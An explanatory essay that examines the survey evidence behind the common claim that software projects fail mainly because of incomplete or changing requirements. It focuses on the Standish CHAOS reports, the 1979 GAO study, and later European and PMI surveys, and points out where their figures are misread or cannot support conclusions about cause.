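# Surveys that blame software project failure on requirements problems, and what they show

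## What the claim says and what would prove it

Organisations that pay for custom software often get it late or over budget, and sometimes never get it. People in the field have worried about this since the 1960s. The standard explanation in textbooks, research papers and sales material is that most software projects fail and that the main reason is bad requirements, meaning that nobody properly worked out what the software was supposed to do. The source usually cited is the Standish Group, a consulting firm that has published surveys of project outcomes since 1994 under the name CHAOS.

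Papers word the claim differently. *Towards the integration of formal specification in the Áncora methodology* (2011) cites Standish for the view that many software engineering problems come from poor specification of requirements. *A Novel Approach in Calculating Stakeholder priority in Requirements Elicitation* (2018) says that "12.3% of the projects" were in trouble because of incomplete requirements. This is wrong, because Standish's percentages for causes are shares of the answers that executives gave, not shares of projects. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) still calls the CHAOS reports the most influential body of research linking software development with failure.

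Much of this citing happens in introductions, where an author needs a problem for the rest of the paper to solve. Robert Glass complained about the habit in a 2006 column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and Bertrand Meyer made the same complaint some years later on the magazine's site. Meyer had asked a well-known software author why he still used the Standish numbers in a talk, and the author replied that there was nothing better.

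The claim combines three statements that need different evidence. The first is that a certain share of projects fail. The second is that the supposed cause, requirements that are incomplete or change during the project, occurs in a certain share of projects. The third is that projects fail because of their requirements and would fail less often if the requirements were better. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For instance, requirements could be incomplete in nearly every project, and most of those projects could still succeed.

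Even the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. *Simulating the Software Development Lifecycle* (2023) quotes CHAOS figures for 2015 in which 29% of projects succeeded and 19% failed. The other 52% were what Standish calls "challenged", meaning they finished but fell short of the plan in some way. On these numbers, "most projects fail" is true only if failure includes falling short of the plan as well as producing nothing.

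Other writers' figures are open to interpretation in the same way. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60–80% of projects ran over on effort or schedule, but that the average overrun was only 30–40%. *Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994), an article in Scientific American, reported that about three quarters of all large systems were "operating failures", a term that covered both systems nobody used and systems that did not work as their owners had intended. *Overspend?* (2013), a study of public-sector IT projects, notes that surveys and case studies of IT portfolios (all the projects that an organisation has running) found no sign of a crisis. These findings need not conflict, since they are based on different measures and on projects of different sizes.

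### Requirements, incomplete and changing

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, a quality it must have, or a limit it must respect to serve the people it is for. A specification is the written set of requirements that developers follow to build the system and that somebody uses to check the result.

A program that schedules meetings might ask the people invited when they are free and then propose a time. "The program must propose a time at which everyone invited is free" is a requirement. So is "only the organiser may see other people's calendars", which limits what the program may show. Twenty or so sentences like these, agreed before the programming starts, would make a specification.

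Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, uses a meeting scheduler to show how easily such a list falls short. Suppose whoever wrote it took for granted that people answer invitations promptly. Then the program can simply wait for the replies. If people don't answer promptly, the program waits and waits, and the specification lacks a requirement for automatic reminders. Even the word "participate" needs pinning down, because somebody who joins by video for ten minutes may or may not count. Burkin follows earlier theorists in writing the general relation as

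SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantee". SofReq is what the software does, Asm is the set of assumptions about the people and devices around it, and Dom is the set of facts that hold regardless, such as that nobody can attend two meetings at once. Together, these must guarantee SysReq, which is what the users need from the whole arrangement. The scheduler that waits forever may satisfy every line of its specification, because the fault is a false assumption in Asm that hid a need.

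Incomplete requirements are needs that exist but that nobody had written down when the developers built the system, such as the missing reminder. Changing requirements are those that somebody alters after work has begun. For example, halfway through the project the company opens an office in Singapore, so the scheduler now has to handle time zones. This distinction is harder to apply in a real project, because the developers see a late request for something the specification doesn't mention in both cases. Whether the time zone request reflects a forgotten need or a new one depends on whether the company already had colleagues in other time zones, which a survey respondent may not know.

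Incomplete requirements and changing requirements are both common. The usual standard for a complete specification, as Burkin gives it, is that it covers every significant requirement, the response to every input and the meaning of every term. Few documents would meet that standard. Agile methods, which seventeen practitioners launched with a manifesto in 2001, treat change as normal, and teams that use them continually reorder their list of requirements. If successful teams alter their requirements every fortnight, then altered requirements in a failed project explain very little about why it failed.

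### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The simplest method is to ask managers or programmers why software projects fail in general and count the answers. This shows what people in the trade believe, which may come from experience or from reading an earlier survey. A respondent who ticks "incomplete requirements" has no particular project in mind, so nobody can check the answer. A factor that people name in this way is a reported cause, whether or not it ever made a project fail. The causes on Standish's list are reported causes, and so are the problems that practitioners link to failure in NaPiRE, an academic series of surveys on requirements problems.

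It is better to ask about one named project, for example whether the scheduler went live and whether the specification left out anything that users turned out to need. These answers are about specific events, so a second person from the same project can confirm or dispute them. If the projects are a fair sample, the researcher can also estimate how often requirements are incomplete. Hindsight can still bias the answers, because respondents know how the project ended and few people remember a failed project's specification as excellent.

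Records such as the specification, the change log and time sheets avoid the problem of hindsight if they were made before the outcome was known. They can also contradict a common belief, as in a case Burkin describes. Boehm and Basili, summarising the evidence on late repairs, had stated that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, or closer to 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems. Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 projects that had followed a method called the Team Software Process. In most cases they found no significant increase in the time it took to resolve issues later, a result that polling would not have revealed. Teams that adopt such a method may be more careful than average, so the finding doesn't disprove the older belief.

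To test whether requirements problems cause failure, researchers need, above all, records of successful projects as well as failed ones. Suppose 100 companies each commission a meeting scheduler, 40 of the projects fail, and 30 of those 40 had incomplete requirements. If 45 of the 60 successes also had incomplete requirements, the chance of failure was 40% with incomplete requirements (30 of 75) and 40% without (10 of 25), so the requirements made no visible difference. If only 15 of the successes had incomplete requirements, the chances were 67% (30 of 45) and 18% (10 of 55), and the requirements look very important. A researcher who studied only the 40 failures would report in either case that 75% had incomplete requirements. That figure has no bearing on cause unless the successes are studied with the same questions, as a comparison group.

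Even with a comparison group, a third factor could explain both poor specifications and failure. Large projects are presumably harder to specify than small ones, and they also fail more often. *Overspend?* cites research by Jones in which the success rate fell sharply as projects grew. Researchers who compare projects without accounting for size could therefore blame the specification for failures caused by size.

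A controlled experiment deals with this through random assignment. Researchers could ask twenty teams to build the same scheduler, with ten teams chosen at random to receive the full specification and the other ten a copy without the reminders and the time zones. The two groups would then differ in size, budget and talent only by chance. With enough teams those differences even out, so a large gap in results must come from the missing requirements. This is the most direct way to establish a cause, but it is only practical for small projects, because nobody will commission forty payroll systems and withhold requirements from half of them. It also can't measure the industry's failure rate or the share of real failures that requirements problems account for. Measuring those takes a fair sample of real projects and a definition of failure that the researchers fixed before they looked at the results.

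### Nine federal contracts

The trouble with studying failures alone is older than the CHAOS reports. In November 1979 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, published GAO's *Contracting For Computer Software Development* (1979). Its staff had sent questionnaires to 163 software contractors and 113 federal employees with experience of such contracts, and had examined nine contracts in detail. The nine were a sorry lot. Their combined cost had gone from an estimated $3.7 million to $6.7 million, and their combined duration from 10.8 years to 20.5. GAO also added up where the money went, on a total that it rounded to $6.8 million:

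| What the government got | Cost | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Software delivered but never successfully used | $3.2 million | 47% |
| Software paid for but not delivered | $1.95 million | 29% |
| Software used but extensively reworked, or later abandoned | $1.3 million | 19% |
| Software usable after changes | $198,000 | 3% |
| Software usable as delivered | $119,000 | 2% |

People quoted these percentages for years as a description of the state of software. Brad Cox used them in his 1986 book on object-oriented programming, then a new way of organising code, and in July 1992 somebody quoted Cox's version to an internet discussion group, with the 47% and the 29% swapped. Foster (1992), replying from British Telecom in *Re: Software costs revisited?*, consulted the original and corrected the swap. He added that he had heard the figures used to support most new ideas at one time or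 another, and that the nine contracts were bound to look bad because they had been selected largely for that reason.

GAO warned that the performance of the nine contracts "cannot be taken as representative" and that some had come to its attention because they were failures. The percentages are shares of dollars, so one large failure outweighs several small successes. Only one of the nine contracts produced software that was usable as delivered, which is 11% of the contracts but under 2% of the money.

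The best check on the nine cases is a survey of federal staff in the same document. In five of the cases, the government paid for software that it never used. But when GAO asked the staff how often that happened, 87 of the 112 who answered (78%) chose "very rare" or "never occurs", and none chose "very common". Half of the staff did say that contracts went over budget more often than not, and 62% said the same about running late. These are opinions about contracts in general, which are weak evidence, but nobody chose the respondents because their projects had failed. The answers support the claim that contracts often ran late and over budget, but not the claim that the government often paid for software it never used.

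GAO found that the agency had failed to specify its requirements adequately in seven of the nine cases, making this the most common cause on its list. This supports the popular claim less strongly than it first appears to, because other causes were also common and the causes overlapped. Poor management during the work, including excessive changes, came up in five cases, as did poor inspection and testing. In the first case, the agency's user requirements were useless, which forced it to make many changes later, so that contract counts under both requirements and management. The questionnaires add some support, because contractors and agencies both put requirements that changed well into the contract among the most important causes, despite having every reason to blame each other.

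But seven out of nine has the same weakness as the 75% in the scheduler example, and the comparison group is a single contract. That contract, the fifth, had good functional specifications, but it also had a diligent project officer, careful contractor selection, close monitoring and proper acceptance tests. Its product was a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), while the other eight were business and administrative systems. GAO believed that the close management would have mattered even without the strong officer and the well-defined problem. That may be true, but with only one success there is no way to tell which of these factors made the difference.

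Glass says people stopped citing the GAO study as proof of a crisis quite soon after one researcher reread it. He describes it as a study of projects known to be failing, which is slightly too strong, because GAO said this of only some of them. The field had no replacement for the study. In 1992 Foster asked the group whether anyone had produced figures of this kind from a representative sample. He had been looking for years and had heard of only one candidate, a survey of 125 American companies whose original report he had never seen. Standish published its first CHAOS report in 1994.

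## The 1994 CHAOS report and its list of causes

The Standish Group began in 1985 as a market research firm that forecast trends in computing. Its founder, Jim Johnson, told Hartmann in an interview for the software site InfoQ that the first CHAOS study grew out of an IBM class Standish was holding in Belgium. The firm was trying to track sales of middleware, which is software that connects other programs, and the numbers didn't come out right. Johnson and Mulder (2016), in *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects*, write that the firm then followed its normal routine of interviews, focus groups and surveys. The resulting report, the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), is only eight pages long in a common reprint. People usually call it the 1994 report, after the year of the survey.

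Standish surveyed 365 IT executive managers in banking, manufacturing, retail, health care, government and other sectors, who reported on a total of 8,380 applications. Their companies were large, medium or small, though "small" meant annual revenue of $100 million to $200 million. Standish also held two focus groups in Boston and two in San Francisco, with 41 executives in all, and interviewed other IT managers.

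The CHAOS survey was big for its time. Few people had asked so many companies in so many industries why their software projects went wrong. Juristo, Moreno and Silva's *Is the European Industry Moving toward Solving Requirements Engineering Problems?* lists earlier field studies of requirements problems. Two of these, from the late 1980s and 1993, covered ten organisations each. GAO's questionnaires had covered only federal contracts.

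Standish sorted projects into three classes. Successful projects (16.2%) finished on time and on budget, with every feature in the original specification. Challenged projects (52.7%) produced a working system but were late, over budget and short of features. Impaired projects (31.1%) were cancelled. The success rate was 9% in large companies, 16.2% in medium ones and 28% in small ones. One or two shortfalls must have been enough for a project to count as challenged, although the definition seems to require all three, because in 7.3% of the responses about challenged projects the system had all its original features.

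*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* disputes the report's definitions, and *How large are software cost overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) disputes its average cost overrun of 189%. The list of causes came from separate questions, so it could be right even if both criticisms are correct.

### What the executives answered

Standish asked the executives for their opinions on why projects succeed, become challenged or get cancelled. The table lists their answers in Standish's order, with its wording slightly shortened.

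| | Success | Challenged | Impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User involvement, 15.9% | Lack of user input, 12.8% | Incomplete requirements, 13.1% |
| 2 | Executive management support, 13.9% | Incomplete requirements and specifications, 12.3% | Lack of user involvement, 12.4% |
| 3 | Clear statement of requirements, 13.0% | Changing requirements and specifications, 11.8% | Lack of resources, 10.6% |
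| 4 | Proper planning, 9.6% | Lack of executive support, 7.5% | Unrealistic expectations, 9.9% |
| 5 | Realistic expectations, 8.2% | Technology incompetence, 7.0% | Lack of executive support, 9.3% |
| 6 | Smaller project milestones, 7.7% | Lack of resources, 6.4% | Changing requirements and specifications, 8.7% |
| 7 | Competent staff, 7.2% | Unrealistic expectations, 5.9% | Lack of planning, 8.1% |
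| 8 | Ownership, 5.3% | Unclear objectives, 5.3% | Didn't need it any longer, 7.5% |
| 9 | Clear vision and objectives, 2.9% | Unrealistic time frames, 4.3% | Lack of IT management, 6.2% |
| 10 | Hard-working, focused staff, 2.4% | New technology, 3.7% | Technology illiteracy, 4.3% |
| | Other, 13.9% | Other, 23.0% | Other, 9.9% |
| | Total, 100.0% | Total, 100.0% | Total, 100.0% |

Each column adds up to exactly 100% because the percentages are shares of the answers, which Standish labels "% of Responses". If they were shares of projects, a column would add up to 100% only if every project had exactly one problem, since a project with absent users, vague requirements and no money would count three times.

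These percentages come from executives' opinions about projects in general. The 8,380 applications were used for the outcome figures, not for the causes, and the report doesn't link any executive's answer to a project that the executive had run.

The rankings may rest on few answers. Standish doesn't print the number, but the percentages narrow it down. They can't be shares of all 365 executives, because 46 of 365 is 12.6% and 47 is 12.9%, so no whole number gives the reported 12.8%. A total of 187 answers reproduces all eleven figures in the challenged column, and 208 does the same for the success column. For the impaired column, 161 fits every row but the first, where it gives 13.0% instead of 13.1%. These totals are inferred, and multiples of them would fit as well. If they are right, lack of user input leads the challenged list with 24 answers, against 23 for incomplete requirements and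 22 for changing ones. Incomplete requirements lead the impaired list by 21 answers to 20, so one changed answer could have reversed the top two.

The same executives supplied both the success and failure columns, so the success column is not independent confirmation. Anyone who blames failure on vague requirements will presumably credit success to clear ones. Standish had information on successful projects, which made up 16.2% of its count, and could have asked whether the requirements were complete in each successful project and each cancelled one. That would have given it the comparison group that GAO lacked. Instead, it asked for general opinions. The report claims that the chance of failure "increases dramatically" without user involvement, executive support and clear requirements, but it contains no figures comparing projects with and without them.

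### How 12% of answers became 12% of projects

Dean Leffingwell, whose company made the requirements management program RequisitePro, was an early user of the list. Leffingwell (1996), in *Calculating Your Return on Investment from More Effective Requirements Management*, reprinted the top three factors for challenged projects under the correct heading, "% of Responses", but presented them as the reasons projects were impaired, which is a different list. He concluded that poor work with users on their requirements and weak discipline in managing those requirements were "the leading cause of software failures". In his example, a team of ten spends $19,900 on RequisitePro and training. Its return on the first project would be 153% if requirements errors fell by 10%, and 913% if they fell by 40%.

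*Managing Software Requirements*, a 1999 textbook by Leffingwell and Widrig, treated the survey's percentages of answers as percentages of projects. It gave lack of user input as a factor in "13 percent of all projects" and incomplete requirements as a factor in "12 percent of projects". Leffingwell and Widrig inferred that at least a third of development projects run into trouble for reasons directly related to requirements, "to the extent that the Standish figures are representative", and advised readers to take such data with a grain of salt. A representative sample would not have corrected the error, because the figures would still have been percentages of answers.

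The second part of the same book, *Understanding User Needs*, contains another version of the claim, in which the 13% are respondents who picked lack of user input as the primary root cause. This is closer to what Standish printed, but the book's next sentence describes the sum of 13% and 12% as "over one quarter of all challenged projects". Leffingwell and Widrig (2003) kept this reading in their second edition.

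Other people copied the mistake. *The requirements problem*, a set of March 2008 lecture slides from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM) in Saudi Arabia, states that incomplete requirements affected "12% of all projects". An undated web page, *Root Causes of Project Success and Failure*, has the same figure and much of the textbook's wording.

One 12% figure in the Standish report is a share of projects, but it doesn't concern causes. The 365 companies had 3,682 applications under development, and 431 of them, or 12%, were on time and on budget. The survey doesn't estimate how many projects had incomplete requirements. The executives could have given the same answers whether the true share was 5% or 95%.

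Other companies besides Leffingwell's found a use for the survey. Highsmith (2001), in *The Chaos Report*, complained that many tool vendors cited the CHAOS numbers on their websites as a key reason to buy. In his view, the reports had "caused a tremendous waste of IT dollars".

### What counts as a requirements problem

Counted narrowly, as incomplete or changing requirements, requirements problems make up 24.1% of the answers about challenged projects (12.3 + 11.8) and 21.8% of those about impaired projects (13.1 + 8.7). That is a substantial share, but most of the answers were about other causes.

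Leffingwell and Widrig reached their "third" by adding lack of user input, which raises the totals to 36.9% for challenged projects and 34.2% for impaired ones. Lack of user input is arguably a requirements problem, since developers who never talk to users will struggle to find out what they need. But users also try out early versions and agree to change how they work, and a project with an excellent specification can still suffer if nobody from the business does this. If lack of user input counts, unclear objectives and unrealistic expectations could count too, which would bring the total for challenged projects to 48.1%.

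The same method can be used to blame management as easily as requirements. Lack of executive support, lack of resources, unrealistic expectations and unrealistic time frames are all arguably failures of management. Together they make up 24.1% of the answers about challenged projects, the same as incomplete and changing requirements. For impaired projects, lack of resources, unrealistic expectations, lack of executive support, lack of planning and lack of IT management add up to 44.1%, about twice the narrow total for requirements.

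The category "other" accounts for 23.0% of the answers for challenged projects, more than any named factor and nearly as much as incomplete and changing requirements combined. If the ten named factors were the ten most common, no cause inside "other" can have had more than 3.7% of the answers, so the category must contain at least seven causes, which Standish doesn't list.

Some later totals are harder to defend. Hussain, Mkpojiogu and Kamal (2016), in *The Role of Requirements in the Success or Failure of Software Projects*, write that the report "established" that requirements practices contributed more than 42% of project success, and that poor ones accounted for more than 43% of the reasons for failure. Standish printed neither figure. The top three success factors add up to 42.8%, but one of them is executive management support, which is not really a requirements practice. The other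 figure may come from adding lack of executive support to the 34.2% for impaired projects, which gives 43.5%.

Standish's own work also drew loose boundaries between the factors. In November 1995 the firm invited 60 IT professionals to a meeting in Massachusetts to break each success factor down into five questions, which it published in *Unfinished Voyages*. The question about having a firm specification was placed under proper planning, "Do I have clear specifications?" under realistic expectations, and finding out what users need under user involvement. Clear statement of requirements included having a risk assessment and a business case. If executives in the 1994 survey used the terms this loosely, some who answered "unrealistic expectations" may have meant a bad specification, and some who answered "incomplete requirements" may have meant a missing business case. The requirements share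 could therefore be too low or too high.

### Politics and competing priorities

Standish used its focus groups and interviews to add detail to the survey figures, and wrote that many of the comments echoed the survey. It quotes nine people, by first name and job, none of whom mentions incomplete requirements.

John, who ran information systems at a government agency, said, "Probably 90% of application project failure is due to politics!" Kathy, a programmer at a telecommunications company, described having to make decisions she knew were wrong. Peter, at a bank, blamed "brain-dead users". Jim, at a medical equipment manufacturer, struggled to get all of the management to agree on one set of rules, and thought a project of any size would fail without that agreement. Bob, at a hospital, named competing priorities as his biggest problem. His employer had reorganised that day, which would take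 people away from his projects and add six months to one of them.

Bill, at a securities firm, came closest to the survey's list when he called changes "the real killers". He may have meant changing requirements or the sort of reorganisation that Bob had just been through.

Standish picked out these few remarks, probably in part because they were lively, so they can't show how common political trouble was. But politics doesn't appear on the lists, and Standish doesn't say whether the executives chose from a set of options or answered in their own words. If they chose from a set that left out politics, John would have had to tick lack of executive support, or "other".

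A story from Sid, a project manager at an insurance company, shows that one project's trouble can fit several of the listed causes. His team of thirty finished two years late, more than a year after the company had stopped selling the product the software was for. This could count as changing requirements, as lack of user involvement (because nobody told the team) or as "didn't need it any longer". The last label appears only on the list for impaired projects, and Sid's team did deliver.

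### Four cases and a score

The report ends with two cancelled projects and two successes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles set out in 1987 to rebuild its system for driving licences and vehicle registration, and had spent $45 million when the project was cancelled in 1993. CONFIRM, a $165 million reservation system for hotels and rental cars, collapsed, and American Airlines settled a lawsuit over it with Budget Rent-A-Car, Marriott and Hilton. The successes were Hyatt's hotel reservation system, which was built for $15 million, ahead of schedule and under budget, with extra features, and a project at Banco Itamarati, a private bank in Brazil.

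Standish gave each case a "success potential" out of 100. Each criterion's points are its share of the answers in the success column, rescaled to leave out "other". Clear statement of requirements, for example, drew 13.0% of all answers, and the listed factors together drew 86.1%, so it gets 13.0 / 86.1, or 15 points. The only exception is user involvement, which has 19 points where the rule gives 18, presumably to bring the total to 100.

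| Criterion | Points | DMV | CONFIRM | Hyatt | Itamarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User involvement | 19 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Executive management support | 16 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear statement of requirements | 15 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Proper planning | 11 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic expectations | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller project milestones | 9 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
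| Competent staff | 8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership | 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear vision and objectives | 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard-working, focused staff | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 29 | 100 | 85 |

The weights measure how often executives mentioned a factor, not how much it matters. A factor that everybody mentions could have less effect on whether a project fails than one that hardly anybody thinks of.

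Standish also knew how each project had ended when it awarded the points. It wrote that the DMV project, with 10 points, "had virtually no chance of success", but the project had already failed by then. The scores also depended on the grader's judgement. Standish said CONFIRM failed because too many people were running it, with executives managing the project themselves, but still gave it all 16 points for executive support. A less generous grader could have marked the same behaviour as a "no". All four projects got a "yes" for realistic expectations, including the two that failed.

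Banco Itamarati fits the popular claim worst, because the project succeeded with a "no" for clear statement of requirements. Six of the ten criteria perfectly separate the two successes from the two failures, and requirements isn't one of them. Without the requirements row, the failures would total 10 and 29 and the successes 85 each, so the gap between them would be just as wide.

Itamarati is an odd case to include in the table, however, so it isn't good evidence that requirements don't matter. Standish describes a strategic redirection of the whole bank, after which net profit grew by 51% in a year and the bank rose from 47th to 15th place in its industry. Standish gives no budget, schedule or list of features, so a reader can't tell whether any software project there met its own definition of success.

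CONFIRM and Hyatt make a better comparison, since both were hotel reservation systems and only Hyatt had clear requirements. But CONFIRM cost eleven times as much and had to satisfy several large companies, and Hyatt also did better on user involvement, planning, milestones, staff, ownership and vision. As with GAO's one good contract, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

Standish was fairly frank about these limits, writing that the study was "hardly in-depth enough" to offer a real solution. It urged the industry to investigate every major software failure and share the findings, as engineers do when a bridge falls down. It still recommended using the success potential chart to forecast a project's outcome, reasoning that the chart was based on IT managers' ideas. *Unfinished Voyages* reused the same weights in a test that readers could apply to their own projects. According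 to Johnson and Mulder, Standish had expected to publish the report once and go back to studying new technologies, but people wanted more.

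## Later surveys that repeated or changed the list

Standish kept revising its list of factors after 1994. Requirements fell from third place to sixth in 1999 and to seventh in 2001, and by 2009 no item on the list mentioned them by name.

The table compares the original list of success factors with the lists in six later Standish Group publications: *CHAOS: A Recipe for Success* (1999), *Extreme CHAOS* (2001), *CHAOS Summary 2009*, *CHAOS Manifesto* (2011), *CHAOS Manifesto 2012* and *CHAOS Report 2015*. Numbers in brackets are the points out of 100 that Standish gave each factor, where it printed them.

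| Edition | First on the list | Item that names requirements | Nearest related item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | User involvement (19) | Clear statement of requirements, 3rd (15) | Realistic expectations, 5th (10) |
| 1999 | User involvement (20) | Firm basic requirements, 6th (5) | Clear business objectives, 3rd (15) |
| 2001 | Executive support (18) | Firm basic requirements, 7th (6) | Minimized scope, 5th (10) |
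| 2009 | User involvement | None | Optimization, 5th |
| 2011 | User involvement (20) | None | Optimization, 5th (11) |
| 2012 | Executive support (19) | None | Optimization, 5th (11) |
| 2015 | Executive sponsorship | None in the first four | Optimization, 4th |

In 2001 the Standish Group explained that the important word in "firm basic requirements" was "basic". It said that changes were bound to come, so a project should settle on a minimal set of requirements, build those features and deliver them quickly. This differed from calling for a clear statement of requirements, because a team could follow the advice with a specification that left out much of what users would eventually want.

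The optimization factor is broader still. In 2009 the Standish Group summarized it as a law that teams always build too much of what they don't need and not enough of what they do. This law combines the old complaint about incomplete requirements with one about specifications that include too much. By 2011 the factor also covered team size, sponsorship and process.

In *What is the Success Potential of Your Projects?*, the consultancy The Process Group interprets "optimization" as optimizing requirements and scope. It considers the changes in rank mostly immaterial because a project needs all the practices on the list. That is a reasonable way to use a checklist, but it doesn't support the claim that requirements are the main cause of failure, because that claim depends on the ranking.

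Requirements still appeared in the text. In 1999 the Standish Group named ignoring changing requirements as one of the basic reasons why projects fail. A scoring sheet for project complexity in its 2011 edition adds one point for "fuzzy undefined requirements", but two for uncooperative peers and three for uncooperative stakeholders.

In 2001, lack of executive support also replaced lack of user involvement as the first cause of failure. Standish said this was because IT professionals had concentrated on user involvement and "in effect, solved this major problem". User involvement led the list again in 2009 and 2011, so if the problem had been solved, it came back.

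Standish also wrote in 2001 that lack of user involvement had traditionally been the number one reason for project failure. In 1994 this was true only of challenged projects, since incomplete requirements led the list for cancelled ones. The later rankings are single lists of success factors, with no separate list for cancelled projects, and Standish treats the absence of the top factor as the top cause of failure.

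Executive sponsorship came second in the CHAOS report's 1994 list of success factors and has swapped places with user involvement several times since. Readers lose track of such changes. In 2019, the chief information officer of the State of Nebraska wrote that executive sponsorship had "always been the primary project success factor in the CHAOS report".

By 2018 Standish had reduced its advice to five "cards". A blog post, *Review CHAOS Report 2018*, describes graphs of the effects of project size, a good sponsor, an agile process with skilled teams, skilled teams in general, and emotionally mature teams. The Standish Group's *Endless Modernization*, which refers to a 2020 edition called *CHAOS 2020: Beyond Infinity*, stresses good sponsors, good teams and good workplaces, and singles out "decision latency", the time an organisation takes to make a decision. Requirements are not among the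 headline factors in either source. Arcidiacono (2026), in *Comparative research on IT project failure rates*, uses Standish data from after 2020 for project outcomes.

### Where the points come from

The fall of requirements from third place probably doesn't count against the popular claim, because Standish probably did not measure the factors again each time, at least not as it had in 1994, when it counted executives' answers to get the points. The 1999 points are all multiples of five, and the 2001 points run 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6 before they level off. Survey answers rarely fall into such regular steps, so somebody presumably chose the numbers.

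Standish acknowledged this in later editions, writing in 2011 and 2012 of the points that "we give" each factor, and in 2015 that its table "reflects our opinion" of how important each factor was. Executive support overtook user involvement between the 2011 and 2012 editions, although both report the same project outcomes, from 2010. Standish had run new surveys and workshops on executive sponsors between the two editions, which may have changed its opinion. In 2009, fearing that companies were answering every failure with more controls, it had dropped financial management and formal methodology from the list, though it still called them important.

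Standish did sometimes publish comparisons that could support a ranking. In 2001 it reported that 46% of successful projects had used a formal project management methodology, against 30% of challenged and failed ones. It concluded that a methodology should raise the chance of success by about 16%, mistaking the difference in methodology use for a difference in success rates. Since 28% of all projects succeeded, the figures imply a success rate of about 37% with a methodology and 23% without. This doesn't prove that the methodology helped, but it is better evidence than an opinion poll.

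The same edition states that 64% of successful projects had used requirements tools, but it gives no matching figure for the other projects, so the number can't show whether using the tools was associated with success. Standish found no correlation between success and having a primary user representative, although it did find one between success and that person's skills.

Standish had argued for years that clear goals were essential, and it gave clear business objectives 15 points as recently as 2012. When it tested this belief in 2015, projects with goals rated "precise" succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for projects with "vague" goals. Standish then advised companies to act rather than try to achieve clarity.

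This result is weaker than it looks. Standish describes the scale partly as a measure of how close a goal was to the organisation's strategy, which is different from clarity. Project size could also explain the gap, since small projects succeeded 61% of the time and the largest only 6%, and a small project may get by with a vague goal. And a team with a vague goal can still write precise requirements for next month's work. Still, anyone who cites Standish in support of clarity at the start of a project has to address its change of position.

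Standish also had products and services to sell. The 2009 summary ends with an advertisement for membership of its CHAOS University. In 2011 Standish recommended faster decisions and better optimization, and announced that it had built a tool for each. In the 2012 edition, subtitled *The Year of the Executive Sponsor*, it moved sponsors to the top of the list and directed readers to its own Executive Sponsor Assessment. By 2015 it included "optimization services" among the four investments it recommended most, and it offered an Optimization Clinic.

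This doesn't show that sales determined the ranking, since a firm that sincerely believes in a factor will also build products for it. But the points were a matter of opinion, so nothing in the method would have prevented sales from doing so.

### Surveys in Europe

Leffingwell and Widrig's textbook supported the CHAOS figures with a mid-1990s European survey by the European Software Process Improvement Training Initiative (ESPITI). About half of the roughly 3,800 respondents rated requirements specification and the management of customer requirements as major problems. ESPITI collected its own data, from a far larger sample than Standish's, but it asked which areas of software work gave people trouble, not why a project had failed. As a training initiative, it also had some reason to look for skills that people lacked.

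A British survey from around 2000 covered 1,027 projects, of which only 130 counted as successful. Craig Larman, who advocates building software in short cycles, cites it in a 2003 book on agile development. He says scope management was the number one problem in 82% of the projects, and he connects this with attempts to write detailed requirements at the start. Leffingwell had used the CHAOS list, which also broadly linked failure to requirements, to argue for managing requirements more thoroughly. The two writers drew nearly opposite lessons about how much to write down in advance.

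Buschermöhle and colleagues published the SUCCESS study in 2006. *Field Study on Requirements Engineering Artefacts and Patterns*, by Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, describes it as a study like CHAOS but of German companies, with the advantage of explaining how the researchers carried it out. So it is a separate survey, not a repeat of Standish's numbers.

Méndez Fernández and colleagues also write that both surveys investigated only failed projects. This is wrong about CHAOS, which also covered successful projects, and doubtful about SUCCESS, whose German title mentions factors in success as well as failure. But they are right that a list of general causes doesn't explain how successful projects cope with the same problems.

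### The Project Management Institute

The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association that sells certifications and training to project managers, has run an annual survey called Pulse of the Profession since 2006. The survey uses PMI's own respondents, so it doesn't reuse CHAOS figures, but it covers projects of all kinds. In 2018, at most 17% of respondents worked for organisations focused mainly on information technology.

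PMI's strongest claim about requirements, based on a May 2014 survey, is that 47% of unsuccessful projects fail to meet their goals because of inaccurate requirements management (*Requirements Management*). A press release, TMCnet's *New Report* (2014), adds that organisations waste $51 million of every $1 billion they spend on projects because of poor requirements management. The survey reached more than 2,000 practitioners, according to *3 Take Aways from PMI's Pulse of the Profession* by Watermark Learning, a training company that cited the survey to argue for planning the requirements process.

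PMI defined the problem broadly, linking requirements to scope creep (uncontrolled growth in what a project has to deliver), poor communication, lack of stakeholder involvement and inadequate sponsor support. A survey devoted to requirements also gets respondents thinking about them before they answer. A chart in PMI's *Requirements Management?* gives only two options for the primary cause, poor requirements management and "other reasons".

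PMI's general survey four years later, *Success in Disruptive Times* (2018), put the question more fairly. It asked 4,455 practitioners about projects their organisations had started in the past 12 months and later deemed failures. Respondents were asked to choose up to three primary causes from a fixed list of sixteen, plus "other". Inaccurate requirements gathering came third at 35%, behind a change in the organisation's priorities (39%) and a change in project objectives (37%).

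The 35% is a share of respondents, so someone whose organisation had one failed project counts the same as someone whose organisation had fifty. The 2014 figure is supposed to be a share of projects, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, if requirements had been the primary cause of nearly half of all failures, one would expect more than 35% of respondents to choose requirements when they could name several causes. The difference in wording may explain some of the gap, because "requirements management" covers more than "requirements gathering".

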